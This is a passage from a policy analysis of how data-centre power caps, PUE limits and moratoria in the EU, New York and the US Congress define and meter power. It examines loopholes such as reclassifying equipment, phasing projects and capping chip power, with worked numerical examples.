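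| 25 MW | 12.5 MW | 37.5 MW | 1.50 |

The last row is plausible, since the Texas data centers described earlier peaked at only 20 to 30% of their approved capacity for years. This site would meet Germany's limit of 1.2 when full but exceed it while it had empty halls. Bitkom (2026) welcomes the draft amendment's accounting for the utilization of IT equipment at new data centers.

Singapore avoids the problem by setting its condition at 100% IT load. The site in the table would pass at 1.20, even in a year when its actual PUE was 1.50. This tests the building's design, which is fair to an operator still waiting for tenants. But a regulator can't confirm it with ordinary meter readings until the building is full, and some buildings never fill up. Until then, the regulator would have to rely on engineering calculations or a test with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in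 for servers.

The EU's March draft would also accept design values from data centers that haven't opened. An operator could volunteer for a label by reporting the figures it expects after two full years of operation, but once the site opened it would have to report actual results from the first year on. A site designed for 1.15 could therefore advertise an A before opening and then drop several classes while it filled.

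Because PUE is a ratio, an operator can improve it by wasting electricity. At half load, the site in the table has a PUE of 1.30, which is class C. If its operator switched on 25 MW of servers doing no useful work, facility power would rise from 65 to 92.5 MW and the PUE would fall to 1.23, class B. Conversely, replacing all the servers in the full building with ones that do the same work on half the power would reduce facility power from 120 to 65 MW but worsen the PUE from 1.20 to 1.30.

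Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft EU scheme for not addressing the efficiency of IT equipment. Singapore, by contrast, requires successful applicants to follow a national efficiency standard for servers and other IT equipment.

### Which equipment counts as IT

Fans show how much depends on the boundary between IT equipment and cooling. Suppose the 120 MW site uses 5 MW for fans in the air-handling units along its walls. Its operator removes them and mounts fans of the same total power on the rack doors, fed from the racks. With the IT meter at the racks, the PUE goes from

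120 ÷ 100 = 1.20 to 120 ÷ 105 = 1.14.

Total draw hasn't changed, and the computers do no more work than before. The site moves from class B to class A, and it could add as much as 6 MW of overhead before exceeding a PUE limit of 1.2.

Liquid cooling can have the reverse effect. Many servers contain their own fans, which count as IT equipment. If the operator replaced 5 MW of these fans with 2 MW of pumps outside the racks, total draw would fall from 120 to 117 MW. But IT power would fall from 100 to 95 MW, so the PUE would rise from 1.2 to 117 ÷ 95 = 1.23, and the site would exceed a limit of 1.2 despite using less electricity.

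An IT cap reverses the incentive. With its fans on the rack doors, the site has 105 MW of IT power and exceeds a 100 MW cap, so the operator would want to move them back to the wall. The operator would also have a reason to count doubtful items as building equipment, such as the pumps in a liquid-cooled rack, the switches that connect halls or the servers that control the cooling. Under a facility cap, the classification doesn't matter, because the meter at the boundary reads 120 MW in every case.

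The reversal also applies to false declarations. An inspector who can read only the facility meter may have to infer IT power by dividing the reading by the operator's declared PUE. If the meter reads 120 MW and the true PUE is 1.2, the site has 100 MW of IT power. If the operator declares a PUE of 1.4, the inspector calculates only 86 MW. Under a 100 MW IT cap, that false PUE would let the site grow until the meter read 140 MW and its real IT power was 117 MW.

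An operator who faces a PUE limit wants to declare a low value, while one who faces an IT cap wants to declare a high one. A rule with both therefore limits how far the operator can misstate PUE in either direction. With a PUE limit of 1.25, the highest value the operator could declare without admitting a violation is 1.25, which reduces the inferred IT power from 100 to 96 MW. The operator could then hide only 4 MW of IT power instead of 14 MW. This only works if both calculations must use the same PUE. If one could use a design value at full load and the other a yearly average, the operator could again hide more.

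### How good the reported data are

The EU has the largest official collection of these figures, but operators supply them. In the first reporting period, in 2024, operators with technical difficulties could leave out both total energy and IT energy, the two numbers needed to calculate PUE. The March draft proposes automatic checks to warn users about errors, which suggests that the early reports contained quite a few. It also lets operators use well-founded estimates where no recognized method exists.

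Automatic checks can catch a PUE below 1 or a figure in the wrong unit. They would have trouble catching a site that reported 1.14 instead of 1.20, since both are ordinary values. The draft has a field for any outside certification the operator already holds, but it leaves mandatory auditing to be considered in a later review, which in the July version was due by the end of 2028.

The reasons to report a low PUE will probably become stronger before then. Linklaters expects banks and public buyers to use the labels, the first of which are due in August 2027. The Commission adopted the labelling scheme on September 21, 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). It also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according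 to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). If those standards include a PUE limit, a site just above it will have a strong reason to move a meter to lower its reported PUE.

Outsiders would have little chance of noticing. The Commission and the member state concerned can see each site's report, but under the 2024 regulation the public gets only national and EU totals and averages. The labels in the March draft add each site's name, operator, approximate location, PUE class and size category. The top size category, "very large", covers anything above 10 MW of IT power. An 11 MW data center and a 1,000 MW one would therefore be in the same category, and a journalist or foreign government couldn't tell from the label whether a site exceeded 100 MW. Data centers that exclusively support a member state's defense or civil protection would not have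 to report.

An official auditor would be better placed, because operators must keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years and report how much spare power and cooling equipment they have. With those records and a site visit, an auditor could check whether the IT meter had moved between two reports, and whether PUE fell because cooling improved or because the operator had reclassified fans as IT equipment.

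### Inferring IT power without trusting the operator

A facility cap needs only a few meters, at the points where power enters, but an IT cap needs many more. A site with 100 MW of IT power and 2 MW UPS units would need at least 50 meters to measure at the UPS units, and could need hundreds or thousands to measure at the racks. An inspector can't easily seal and read them all, so inferring IT power from a facility reading is attractive despite its weaknesses.

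The inspector could avoid relying on the operator's declaration by dividing every facility reading by the same number, such as 1.2. A 100 MW IT cap would then be equivalent to a 120 MW facility cap, and data centers in cool climates would regain their advantage.

A regulator could instead set a factor for each climate zone, for example 1.15 in a cool zone and 1.3 in a hot one. To allow 100 MW of IT power, it would then limit facilities to 115 MW in the cool zone and 130 MW in the hot one. Operators with unusually good cooling could still exceed the intended 100 MW. In the cool zone, a site with a true PUE of 1.1 could run about 105 MW of IT equipment, an excess of 5%. The false declaration of 1.4 in the earlier example would have allowed an excess of 17%, and the operator could have declared an even higher number.

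## New York and the US moratorium bill: what a site can consume

An inspector can calculate IT power from a facility meter only once a data center is running. A moratorium on construction has to apply earlier, when officials have only a design to assess. An executive order in New York and a bill in the US Congress therefore cover sites based on the power they could use as well as the power they do use. A second New York measure, which the legislature has passed, uses peak demand instead.

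### Where the three measures stand

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, and it remains in force. The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to hold certain permit applications for data centers of 50 MW or more until another agency finishes an environmental review. Hochul has said the review will take about a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for it. The order does set a deadline of February 12, 2027, for a white paper on connecting large loads.

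The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, A11560, on June 4. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop the DEC for one year from issuing new permits to data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Hochul has not signed it. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on December 2 that the bill was on its way to her desk.

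The federal measure is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, and the centers' effects on electricity bills and the environment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same text in the House in June. As of August, LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) showed no action on either version after its referral to committee. House Democrats called for its passage again on November 17, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a Republican senator's call for a pause in the same month. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends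 on January 3, 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### The three definitions side by side

The column for the executive order relies on published summaries of its definition. The other two columns follow the bills' own wording.

| Question | Executive Order 62 | A11560 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more | More than 20 MW plus a rack-power or liquid-cooling test, or any size if the site runs AI "at scale" |
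| Quantity | Power that equipment consumes "or can consume" | Peak demand | Maximum rated power capacity or total peak load |
| Whose rating counts | Not specified | No rating involved | Not specified |
| Backup equipment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| On-site generation | Not specified | Not specified, but the site must have some link to a utility | Not specified |
| Interval for measuring a peak | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
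| Buildings that count together | Those on the same or contiguous sites | Those at the same site under common ownership or control | Those on the same, adjacent or connected sites with a common owner, operator or parent |

Most of the table cells that matter for enforcement are empty. A regulator could fill some of them by issuing guidance, and the wording of each text makes some answers more natural than others.

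### New York's order: 50 MW of what?

*New York State E.O. 62*, from the newsletter ISOC LIVE, gives the fullest account of the order's definition. It describes a data center as a facility or group of facilities that houses computing or telecommunications equipment, and lists characteristics of that equipment, including that it will "consume or can consume 50 megawatts of energy or more". Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) structures the definition the same way. Read literally, the definition applies the 50 MW threshold to the servers and other equipment in the building, which would make the threshold a measure of IT power.

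Most lawyers have read it differently. The law firm Foley & Lardner says the order covers any data center "capable of using" 50 MW, which suggests facility power. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* refers to facilities with "loads" of 50 MW or more. Cuddy & Feder describes the covered facilities as needing at least 50,000 kW of "continuous electricity", which sounds more like an average.

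These may just be loose paraphrases, but the differences could decide a real case. Suppose a site has 45 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2, so the whole facility could need 54 MW on a hot day. Its highest draw so far has been 48 MW, and its average is 36 MW.

| Reading of the 50 MW test | Power that counts | Does the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| What the computing equipment can consume | 45 MW | No |
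| What the whole facility can consume | 54 MW | Yes |
| The facility's highest load so far | 48 MW | No |
| The facility's continuous load, taken as its average | 36 MW | No |

The DEC will probably use the second reading. It suits the state's aim of protecting the grid, and it fits the words "can consume" better than the last two.

That wording implies answers to some of the other questions. A second power path or a spare UPS doesn't increase what a site can consume, because the servers use the same power whichever path supplies it. Backup generators produce electricity rather than consume it, so they shouldn't count either. On-site turbines can't reduce the figure, because a server that runs on gas power still consumes that power. The measurement interval hardly matters, since a site that has drawn 50 MW for even a few seconds can consume 50 MW.

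The order's research exemption is a wider gap. It covers facilities used mainly for research, such as quantum computing or biomedical research. An AI company could argue that a campus for training experimental models qualifies, and Davis Polk suggests that clients check whether an exclusion applies to them. A11560 is stricter and exempts a research facility only if a public research institution owns most of it, operates it or otherwise controls it.

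### A11560: peak demand without a meter reading

To count as a data center under A11560, a facility must have a peak demand of at least 1 MW for computing, data processing, web hosting or similar services. A data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more is a "large data center" and falls under the moratorium. The bill's wording doesn't limit the 20 MW to computing, so a private hospital campus with a 1 MW server room and 20 MW of total demand would seem to qualify, which the legislature almost certainly didn't intend.

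On electricity bills, "peak demand" commonly means the highest average power draw over any 15 or 30 minutes. The moratorium bill doesn't specify an interval. It also has to cover planned buildings, which have no meter readings, so officials would have to rely on the developer's projected peak, as in Texas.

Other parts of the bill use different terms. The New York State Assembly text applies its renewable energy rules to data centers with a "peak load" of 5 MW, and its wage rules to those with a "peak demand capacity" of 5 MW. If "capacity" has any effect, a site built for 6 MW that never draws more than 4 MW would have to follow the wage rules but not the renewable energy rules. The bill defines none of these terms. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* quotes Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, describing the moratorium as covering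 a "peak load" of over 20 MW, so she probably regards the terms as interchangeable.

A facility that generates its own power can still count as a data center. To qualify, it must receive electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, have asked for such service, or have caused a utility to spend money on providing it. A site like Colossus 2, which ran without grid power, would still meet this condition if it took city water or bought gas from a local utility. To avoid meeting it, a developer would need an independent supply of all three.

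A site that meets the condition is a data center, but whether it is a large one depends on its peak demand, which a utility would normally read at its own meter. A site with 19 MW from the grid and 20 MW from turbines might have a peak demand of 19 MW or 39 MW, depending on whether the turbines count. Adding the words "from all sources" to the bill could settle this.

### The federal bill: a rating or a load

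A site meets the federal bill's main power test if it exceeds 20 MW on either of two measures. The first, "total peak power load", should include self-generated power, since "total" makes little sense otherwise. The second, "maximum rated power capacity", is harder to interpret because the rating could come from the chip maker, the transformer maker, the building's design engineer or the utility that approved the connection.

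The choice of definition matters because data centers have backup equipment. A data center that needs 12 MW and has two complete power paths can't draw more than 12 MW, but its power equipment is rated for 24 MW in total. The federal bill defines a data center as all the buildings, equipment and "other stationary items" on the site, which seems to include both paths. On that reading, the 12 MW data center would exceed a 20 MW threshold. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act avoids this problem by counting only non-redundant connected power, and similar wording would fix the federal bill.

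The word "stationary" might also cause trouble, because a developer could argue that servers in trailer-mounted containers are mobile, as SpaceXAI argued its turbines were.

The bill doesn't specify an interval for measuring peak load, but this omission matters less than in A11560 because a site's load should rarely exceed its maximum rating. The rating will therefore normally determine whether the bill covers the site.

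#### The rack and cooling conditions

A site above 20 MW must also have equipment typical of AI. It meets this condition if it can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack, uses liquid to cool individual components, or submerges hardware in liquid.

Current AI systems pass easily. With 72 chips of 1 kW each and the factor of 1.53 for the rest of the server, a rack needs

72 × 1 kW × 1.53 = 110 kW,

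more than five times the minimum. The condition also catches some sites that aren't built for AI. A cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in liquid meets it, and so does a 25 MW cloud data center with a single 20 kW rack.

An AI operator could avoid it by putting one air-cooled server in each rack, since a server with eight of the same chips needs about 12 kW. For 50,000 chips, this would take 6,250 racks instead of about 700. The building would be much larger, and the longer cables between the chips would slow some kinds of training.

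When a definition requires two features, developers can escape it by avoiding either one. A Dutch rule has the same weakness. In 2022 the Netherlands barred "hyperscale" data centers from most of the country, defining them as sites of more than 10 hectares with an electrical connection of 70 MW or more. A 200 MW site on 9 hectares falls outside that definition. AI equipment is compact enough to make such a site realistic. If each of the 700 racks needs 10 square meters, including aisles, together they occupy 0.7 hectares. On a 9-hectare site, that leaves more than 8 hectares for the cooling equipment, substation and generators of a data center that draws over 100 MW.

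#### AI "at scale"

The federal bill also covers any data center used "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", with no minimum power and no rack or cooling condition. The Dutch rule has no such provision. The operator who spread 50,000 chips over 6,250 racks would therefore still fall under the bill.

This clause closes most of the loopholes in the power test, but it makes the law vague because the bill doesn't define "at scale". A 10 MW site could hold thousands of H100 chips, which many people would call large, while a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on a few servers should be exempt. The developer of a site between those sizes would have to guess whether the law applies. The clause also depends on what a site is used for, so an inspector would need to know what software runs there. A power threshold is attractive partly because it makes that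 unnecessary.

The ban on "upgrading" could matter more for computing than any of the megawatt figures, but the bill doesn't define this term either. If replacing old chips with new ones counts as upgrading, the ban would stop the growth in computing that an ordinary power cap allows as chips become more efficient. If only new buildings and power equipment count, that growth of about 40% a year could continue.

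### Idle equipment and how to hide it

A capability test is meant to count power that a site could start using without further permission. Suppose a site has power and cooling equipment for 100 MW but has never drawn more than 45 MW. A 50 MW threshold based on metered peaks wouldn't cover it, even though its owner could double the load by filling the racks. A "can consume" test would cover it from the start.

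The difficulty is deciding what "can" includes. A site can't run for long above the capacity of its weakest component. If the transformers can carry 80 MW but the cooling can support a total load of 45 MW, the site can consume 45 MW. A developer who wants to stay below 50 MW might therefore build everything else for 80 MW and leave out some chillers until the permit arrives. Adding them later would take far less time than building a new data center.

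Large transformers often have several ratings, for instance 30 MVA without fans, 40 MVA with some of the fans running and 50 MVA with all of them. Under the federal bill, the highest rating counts, because the text says "maximum". But an owner could also order a derated transformer, built for 60 MVA but labeled 49 MVA. An inspector who reads only the plate would miss this, but would have a better chance of catching it by comparing the plate with the manufacturer's test report or the size of the cables and circuit breakers.

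**Software limits.** Operators can set the maximum power of an AI chip in software. Suppose a developer must keep facility power just below 50 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. At full power, each 1 kW chip adds 1.74 kW of IT power and 2.09 kW of facility power, so about 23,900 chips fit. If the operator limits each chip to 700 watts and the other equipment draws the same power, each chip adds 1.73 kW of facility power, and about 28,900 chips fit. The operator could remove the limit remotely in minutes, which would raise facility power to 60 MW.

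Read naturally, "can consume" should ignore a limit that the operator is free to remove. A site whose transformers and cooling could support only 50 MW would be different, because its software limit would match a physical one. A test of metered peak demand would not count the extra 10 MW until the operator used it.

Executive Order 62 applies to expansions as well as new construction. If a developer builds 45 MW and later applies to add another 45 MW, the DEC should treat the second application as one for a 90 MW data center. But by then the first phase will already be running, and the moratorium may be over. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) notes that the DEC may require applicants to state whether a permit relates to a data center. This helps the DEC spot data centers behind ordinary-looking applications, but to catch phased projects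 it would also have to ask about the final size.

A11560 is easier to get around because its moratorium exempts modifications of permits already issued. A developer could obtain a permit for 19 MW and then ask to modify it for a larger site. The one-year term limits the gain from this, but a permanent cap with the same exemption would encourage it. The federal bill may have a similar gap. Its ban on upgrades applies to AI data centers, and under the power test a 19 MW site doesn't count as one until it exceeds 20 MW.

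A New York developer may be able to avoid the pause without shrinking or splitting a project, because the order covers only discretionary approvals from the DEC. Davis Polk writes that projects needing only registrations or coverage under existing general permits can still proceed. Local approvals also continue. A 200 MW site with a grid connection might therefore go ahead if its design avoids wetlands and other triggers for a discretionary permit. A site with its own gas plant would find that harder because it would need an air permit. The order will probably most affect self-generating sites, which grid-based rules tend to miss.

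### Two 15 MW buildings next door to each other

The federal bill counts buildings as one data center if they are on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and also either have the same owner or operator or belong to companies under common control. The number of tenants makes no difference.

Suppose two unrelated landlords own adjoining buildings of 15 MW each, and one company rents both. The buildings pass the location test, but their owners are different, so whether they count as one data center depends on who operates them. If the tenant runs the power and cooling as well as the servers, it operates both buildings, and together they form a 30 MW data center.

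In a colocation arrangement, the landlords would run the buildings and the tenant only its servers. This looks like a way out, but it may not work. The bill's definition includes equipment and gives server racks as an example, and the tenant owns the racks in both buildings. Those racks could count as a data center by themselves. If each building's 15 MW is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.2, the tenant has

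2 × 15 ÷ 1.2 = 25 MW

of IT equipment, which is still over the threshold. At a peak PUE of 1.4 it has 21.4 MW. Only at 1.5 or above would the tenant's equipment fall to 20 MW or less.

| Arrangement of the two buildings | Size under the federal power test | Above 20 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 30 MW | Yes |
| Two owners with the same parent company | 30 MW | Yes |
| Unrelated owners, one tenant that operates both buildings | 30 MW | Yes |
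| Unrelated owners that operate the buildings, one tenant with its own servers | 21–25 MW for the tenant's servers | Probably |
| Unrelated owners and unrelated tenants | 15 MW each | No |

The tenant could try to reach the last row by renting each building through a different company, but the common-control clause prevents this if the tenant controls both companies. It could instead buy computing from a different independent cloud provider in each building. The providers would then own the servers, and the power test would count two 15 MW sites even if all the chips worked on one model. If that work counts as AI at scale, though, each building is covered on its own, regardless of ownership.

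A11560 would probably not cover the two buildings, because it combines facilities only if they are "under common ownership or control at the same site". It doesn't specify whether adjoining lots are the same site. Control can arise by contract, but the bill defines it as the power to direct another entity's management and policies. An ordinary lease doesn't give a tenant that power over its landlord.

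The two buildings are too small for Executive Order 62, but if they were 30 MW each, they would total 60 MW. The summaries of the order contain no ownership test, so facilities on contiguous sites can form a group whoever owns them. This is the hardest of the three rules to evade with shell companies, but it could also group two competitors with neighboring plots in an industrial park. Neither could be sure of staying below 50 MW without knowing the other's plans.

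The federal bill's phrase "otherwise connected" is also unclear. A power cable between two sites should surely count, which would make the Memphis and Mississippi parts of Colossus 2 one site. If a fiber-optic link counts too, all of a cloud company's data centers in the country might be one site. That reading would suit a law aimed at training runs spread over several locations, but it would turn a site threshold into nearly a company-wide limit.

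### Do developers build just below the line?

The evidence that developers size projects to avoid thresholds is anecdotal. The clearest example is legal advice, which doesn't show that any developer has acted on it. Nine days after Hochul signed the order, Davis Polk told clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they could restructure them below 50 MW. Foley & Lardner warned that a project designed to fall under 50 MW could still face a 20 MW threshold if the governor and legislature reach a compromise. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) urged developers to check their projects against every threshold in the order and the bill.

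The Texas figures don't settle the question either. The 157 sites between 25 and 75 MW on ERCOT's April list average 56 MW, somewhat above the middle of the range. They could be scattered around that average for ordinary reasons, such as the size of a standard building or the spare capacity at a local substation. But the average would be the same if half were at 74 MW and the rest averaged 38 MW.

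ERCOT could test whether developers are avoiding the 75 MW threshold by counting projects in narrow bands on both sides of it. If they are, there should be many more projects at 70 to 75 MW than at 75 to 80 MW, and the difference should have grown after Senate Bill 6 became law in June 2025. A surplus that predates the law would point to some other cause. ERCOT would also have to group requests by owner and location, or it would count a 148 MW campus that applied as two 74 MW projects as two separate data centers.

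In New York, developers splitting projects to get below 50 MW is probably a bigger risk than developers trimming them. A developer with a 55 MW project can give up a tenth of it to avoid an indefinite wait, but few projects there are that small. Gonzalez counts 28 large data centers in the state's connection queue, totaling 9,682 MW, an average of 346 MW each. To get below 50 MW, the developer of an average-sized project would have to give up more than 85% of it or divide it into seven sites far enough apart that the DEC wouldn't count them as contiguous.

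## What meters record at AI clusters

A limit on metered power, unlike a construction moratorium, applies only once a data center is running. AI clusters usually draw much less than their equipment's rated power. The gap depends on the workload, where the meter is placed and the period over which it averages.

### Training and inference

Some of the best public measurements of power use in AI training come from eight-chip H100 servers, which the manufacturer rates at 10.2 kW each. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark runs on a commercial cluster. The table gives power as a share of the server's rating.

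| Workload | Servers | Duration | Average draw | Highest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a language model | 64 | 57 minutes | 75% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 8 | 5 minutes | 76% | 86% |
| The same fine-tuning task on more servers | 64 | 2 minutes | 58% | 86% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model | 1 | 8 hours | 76% | 83% |
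| Training an image classifier, large batches | 1 | 5 hours | 56% | 64% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 1 | 27 hours | 45% | 49% |

No run averaged more than 76% of the rating. A server drew 82% during a stress test of all its chips and processors, and an idle server drew 18%. The two-minute run probably has a low average because starting and stopping took up much of it. In the last row, the small batches left the chips waiting for data. The last three rows come from Brookhaven, which took readings every five minutes, so it could have missed short peaks that the two-second readings on the commercial cluster would have caught.

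Even the 64 servers training GPT-3 drew less than 0.5 MW together, so these results may not carry over exactly to a 100 MW campus.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, draws power less steadily because customer demand varies. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives 300 W for an H100 chip working on one request and 600 W for 128 at once, or 43% and 86% of the chip's 700 W rating. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured about 420 W on newer Blackwell cards with a 600 W limit, or 70%. These readings are for chips alone, so they don't compare directly with the server percentages above.

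Chips in a training cluster also tend to reach peak power together, while separate inference requests peak at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training leaves only about 3% of rated power unused at its peak, while inference leaves 21%. A cap on peak power would therefore restrict a training cluster more than an inference cluster with the same chips.

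### From the chip to the switchboard

Large cloud companies rarely disclose how much power their facilities draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts, describing a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

Each rack there holds 36 chips, which account for about 35 kW of its 49 kW power budget. Most of the rest goes to processors, switches and conversion losses. A cap that relied on the chips' own power sensors would miss about 30% of each rack's power budget. Those sensors are also accurate only to within about 5%, according to Vercellino and colleagues.

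The racks' power supplies have meters too, but Meta's engineers found that these meters consistently read high. The engineers matched the more accurate sensors on the electrical panels more closely by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. An inspector who added up each rack's maximum readings would overstate the site's draw.

The rated maximum of everything in a rack adds up to 72 kW, nearly 50% more than the rack's power budget. Across about 2,300 racks, nameplate power is 166 MW and budgeted power is 113 MW. The site's nominal size also depends on the definition. It has 60 main switchboards. Meta used to assume 2.5 MW of IT power for each, which would give 150 MW, but it planned this cluster at 2.7 MW each, or 162 MW. The switchboards are rated at around 3 MW each, or about 180 MW in total, which includes power for cooling.

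### Estimating a year's average

Researchers have to estimate the average draw of US data centers because operators don't publish enough meter readings. The newest figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory are by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They calculate a server's annual average as

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization).

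AI servers are assumed to idle at 20% of their rated power. Utilization is 80% for training servers but reaches only 20% for inference servers by 2030, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. If a busy server draws 76% of its rating, as in the best-loaded H100 runs, a training server averages 65% of its rating over the year and an inference server 31%.

The laboratory estimates that the average power draw of servers with eight AI chips passes 4 kW in 2026. That is about half of what an H100 server draws while training a language model, mainly because the average includes inference servers that sit idle for long periods.

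The idle figure is uncertain. Industry experts told the laboratory that idle power could reach 50% of the rating at sites that keep servers ready to answer quickly, which would raise the inference average from 31% to 55%. In a milder case, with idle power and inference utilization both at 30% and the number of servers unchanged, US data centers use 782 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of megawatt-hours) in 2030 instead of 649.

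The range in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* also comes from an assumption about load. The study covers 403 sites from May 2024 to April 2025, with an average facility capacity of about 40 MW. It multiplies their capacity by four possible load levels:

| Assumed average load | Energy in one year | Average draw of all 403 sites |
|---|---|---|
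| 48% | 68 TWh | 7.8 GW |
| 58% | 82 TWh | 9.4 GW |
| 66.3% | 93 TWh | 10.6 GW |
| 70% | 99 TWh | 11.3 GW |

The sites would have complied with a 10 GW ceiling on their average draw under the lower two assumptions and exceeded it under the higher two. Such an estimate is useful for planning, but a regulator would need meter readings to enforce the ceiling.

### The averaging interval

Even a perfect meter's reading depends on the measurement interval. Suppose a training site draws 120 MW for 50 seconds of every minute and 30 MW for the other 10 seconds, when its chips exchange results. It trains for 80% of the year and idles at 30 MW for the rest.

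| What the cap counts | Reading | Below 100 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest second | 120 MW | No |
| Highest 15 minutes | 105 MW | No |
| Average over the year | 90 MW | Yes |

Electrical equipment tolerates short peaks. Ardestani and colleagues report that a panel feeding Meta's racks can carry 10% more than its rating for 17 minutes, but trips after a minute at 40% above its rating. Meta's control software therefore acts on a seven-second average. A cap on power in any single second would be stricter than the equipment requires.

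For AI, the choice between a peak and a yearly average matters most. Ignoring idle power, a 200 MW cluster that runs for half a year uses as much energy as a 100 MW cluster that runs all year:

200 MW × 4,380 hours = 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876 GWh.

A 100 MW cap on annual average power allows both clusters, while a 100 MW cap on peak power allows only the smaller one. With the same kind of chips, the larger cluster finishes the same training run in half the time.

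According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by a US electricity research institute, the largest training runs now last more than 100 days. Under a 100 MW average cap, a developer could train at 200 MW for 100 days and use 480 GWh, or 55% of the yearly allowance. A 100 MW peak cap would stretch the same run to 200 days but wouldn't prevent it.

Idle power makes a cap on average power somewhat stricter. If the 200 MW cluster drew 40 MW while idle, running at full power for half the year would bring its average to 120 MW. To stay within a 100 MW average, it could run at full power for only 137 days a year, unless the operator switched the servers off between runs.

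The cap set in the law would have to change with the metering interval. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that peak power was on average 1.5 times average power at supercomputers where both figures were known. For such a machine, a 100 MW cap on peak power is about as strict as a 67 MW cap on average power. The averages came from benchmark runs, so the gap is probably wider over a whole year, which includes idle periods.

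### How much computing survives a cut in power

An operator can comply with a metered cap by lowering its chips' power limits in software, without removing any chips. The table combines measurements by Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, results for Blackwell cards from *Where Does the Energy Go?*, and Meta's simulations of large-scale training.

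| Chip and task | Power limit | Share of highest limit | Speed compared with highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, training (simulated) | 1,000 W | 83% | 95% |
| GB200, training (simulated) | 900 W | 75% | 88% |
| H100 and H200, matrix multiplication | 500 W | 71% | about 83% |
| H100, moving data to and from memory | 200 W | 29% | about 100% |
| Blackwell, answering one request | 400 W | 67% | about 100% |
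| Blackwell, answering one request | 300 W | 50% | 32% |

The results vary because a lower limit mainly slows the chip's computing units, while its memory keeps running at full speed. Tasks that spend most of their time waiting for memory lose little speed until the limit becomes very low. The Blackwell card was already drawing only about 420 W, so the 400 W limit saved hardly any power. With a 300 W limit, the card lost two thirds of its speed.

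*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of training measurements, from 131 half-hour runs on up to 32 H200 chips with power limits from 200 to 700 W. The researchers divided the percentage cut in power by the percentage loss of speed and got ratios from 1.10 to 2.67. At those ratios, a 30% cut in chip power would leave roughly 73% to 89% of the speed, though the conversion is imprecise because each ratio averages mild and severe cuts. The median ratio was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, and 2.10 for fine-tuning models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

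Cutting chip power by 30% reduces the whole site's power by a smaller percentage. In the earlier example of 50,000 chips, each 1 kW chip accounts for 2.09 kW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. If the other IT equipment draws the same power as before, cutting the chip to 700 W saves 0.36 kW, or 17% of facility power. At the median ratio for dense models, the site would lose 24% of its speed to save 17% of its power, so switching off 17% of the chips might be better.

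Mild cuts work better. To bring that site from 104 MW to just under 100 MW, the operator could remove about 4% of the chips or lower every chip's power by about 7%. If the chips responded like Meta's GB200s, lowering their power would reduce the site's computing by only about 2%.

### The Phoenix test

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 field test in Phoenix, Arizona, which showed that software can lower a cluster's power draw on request and keep it down. The test used 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center. On two days when local utilities expected high demand, the software reduced power over 15 minutes, kept it 25% below the usual average for three hours, and then gradually raised it again.

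The software could lower chips' power limits, pause jobs or give a job fewer chips. It first sorted jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Some inference jobs had to run at full speed, while the most flexible training jobs could lose up to half their speed over several hours. Every job stayed within its allowance on those days and in a wider series of 33 experiments.

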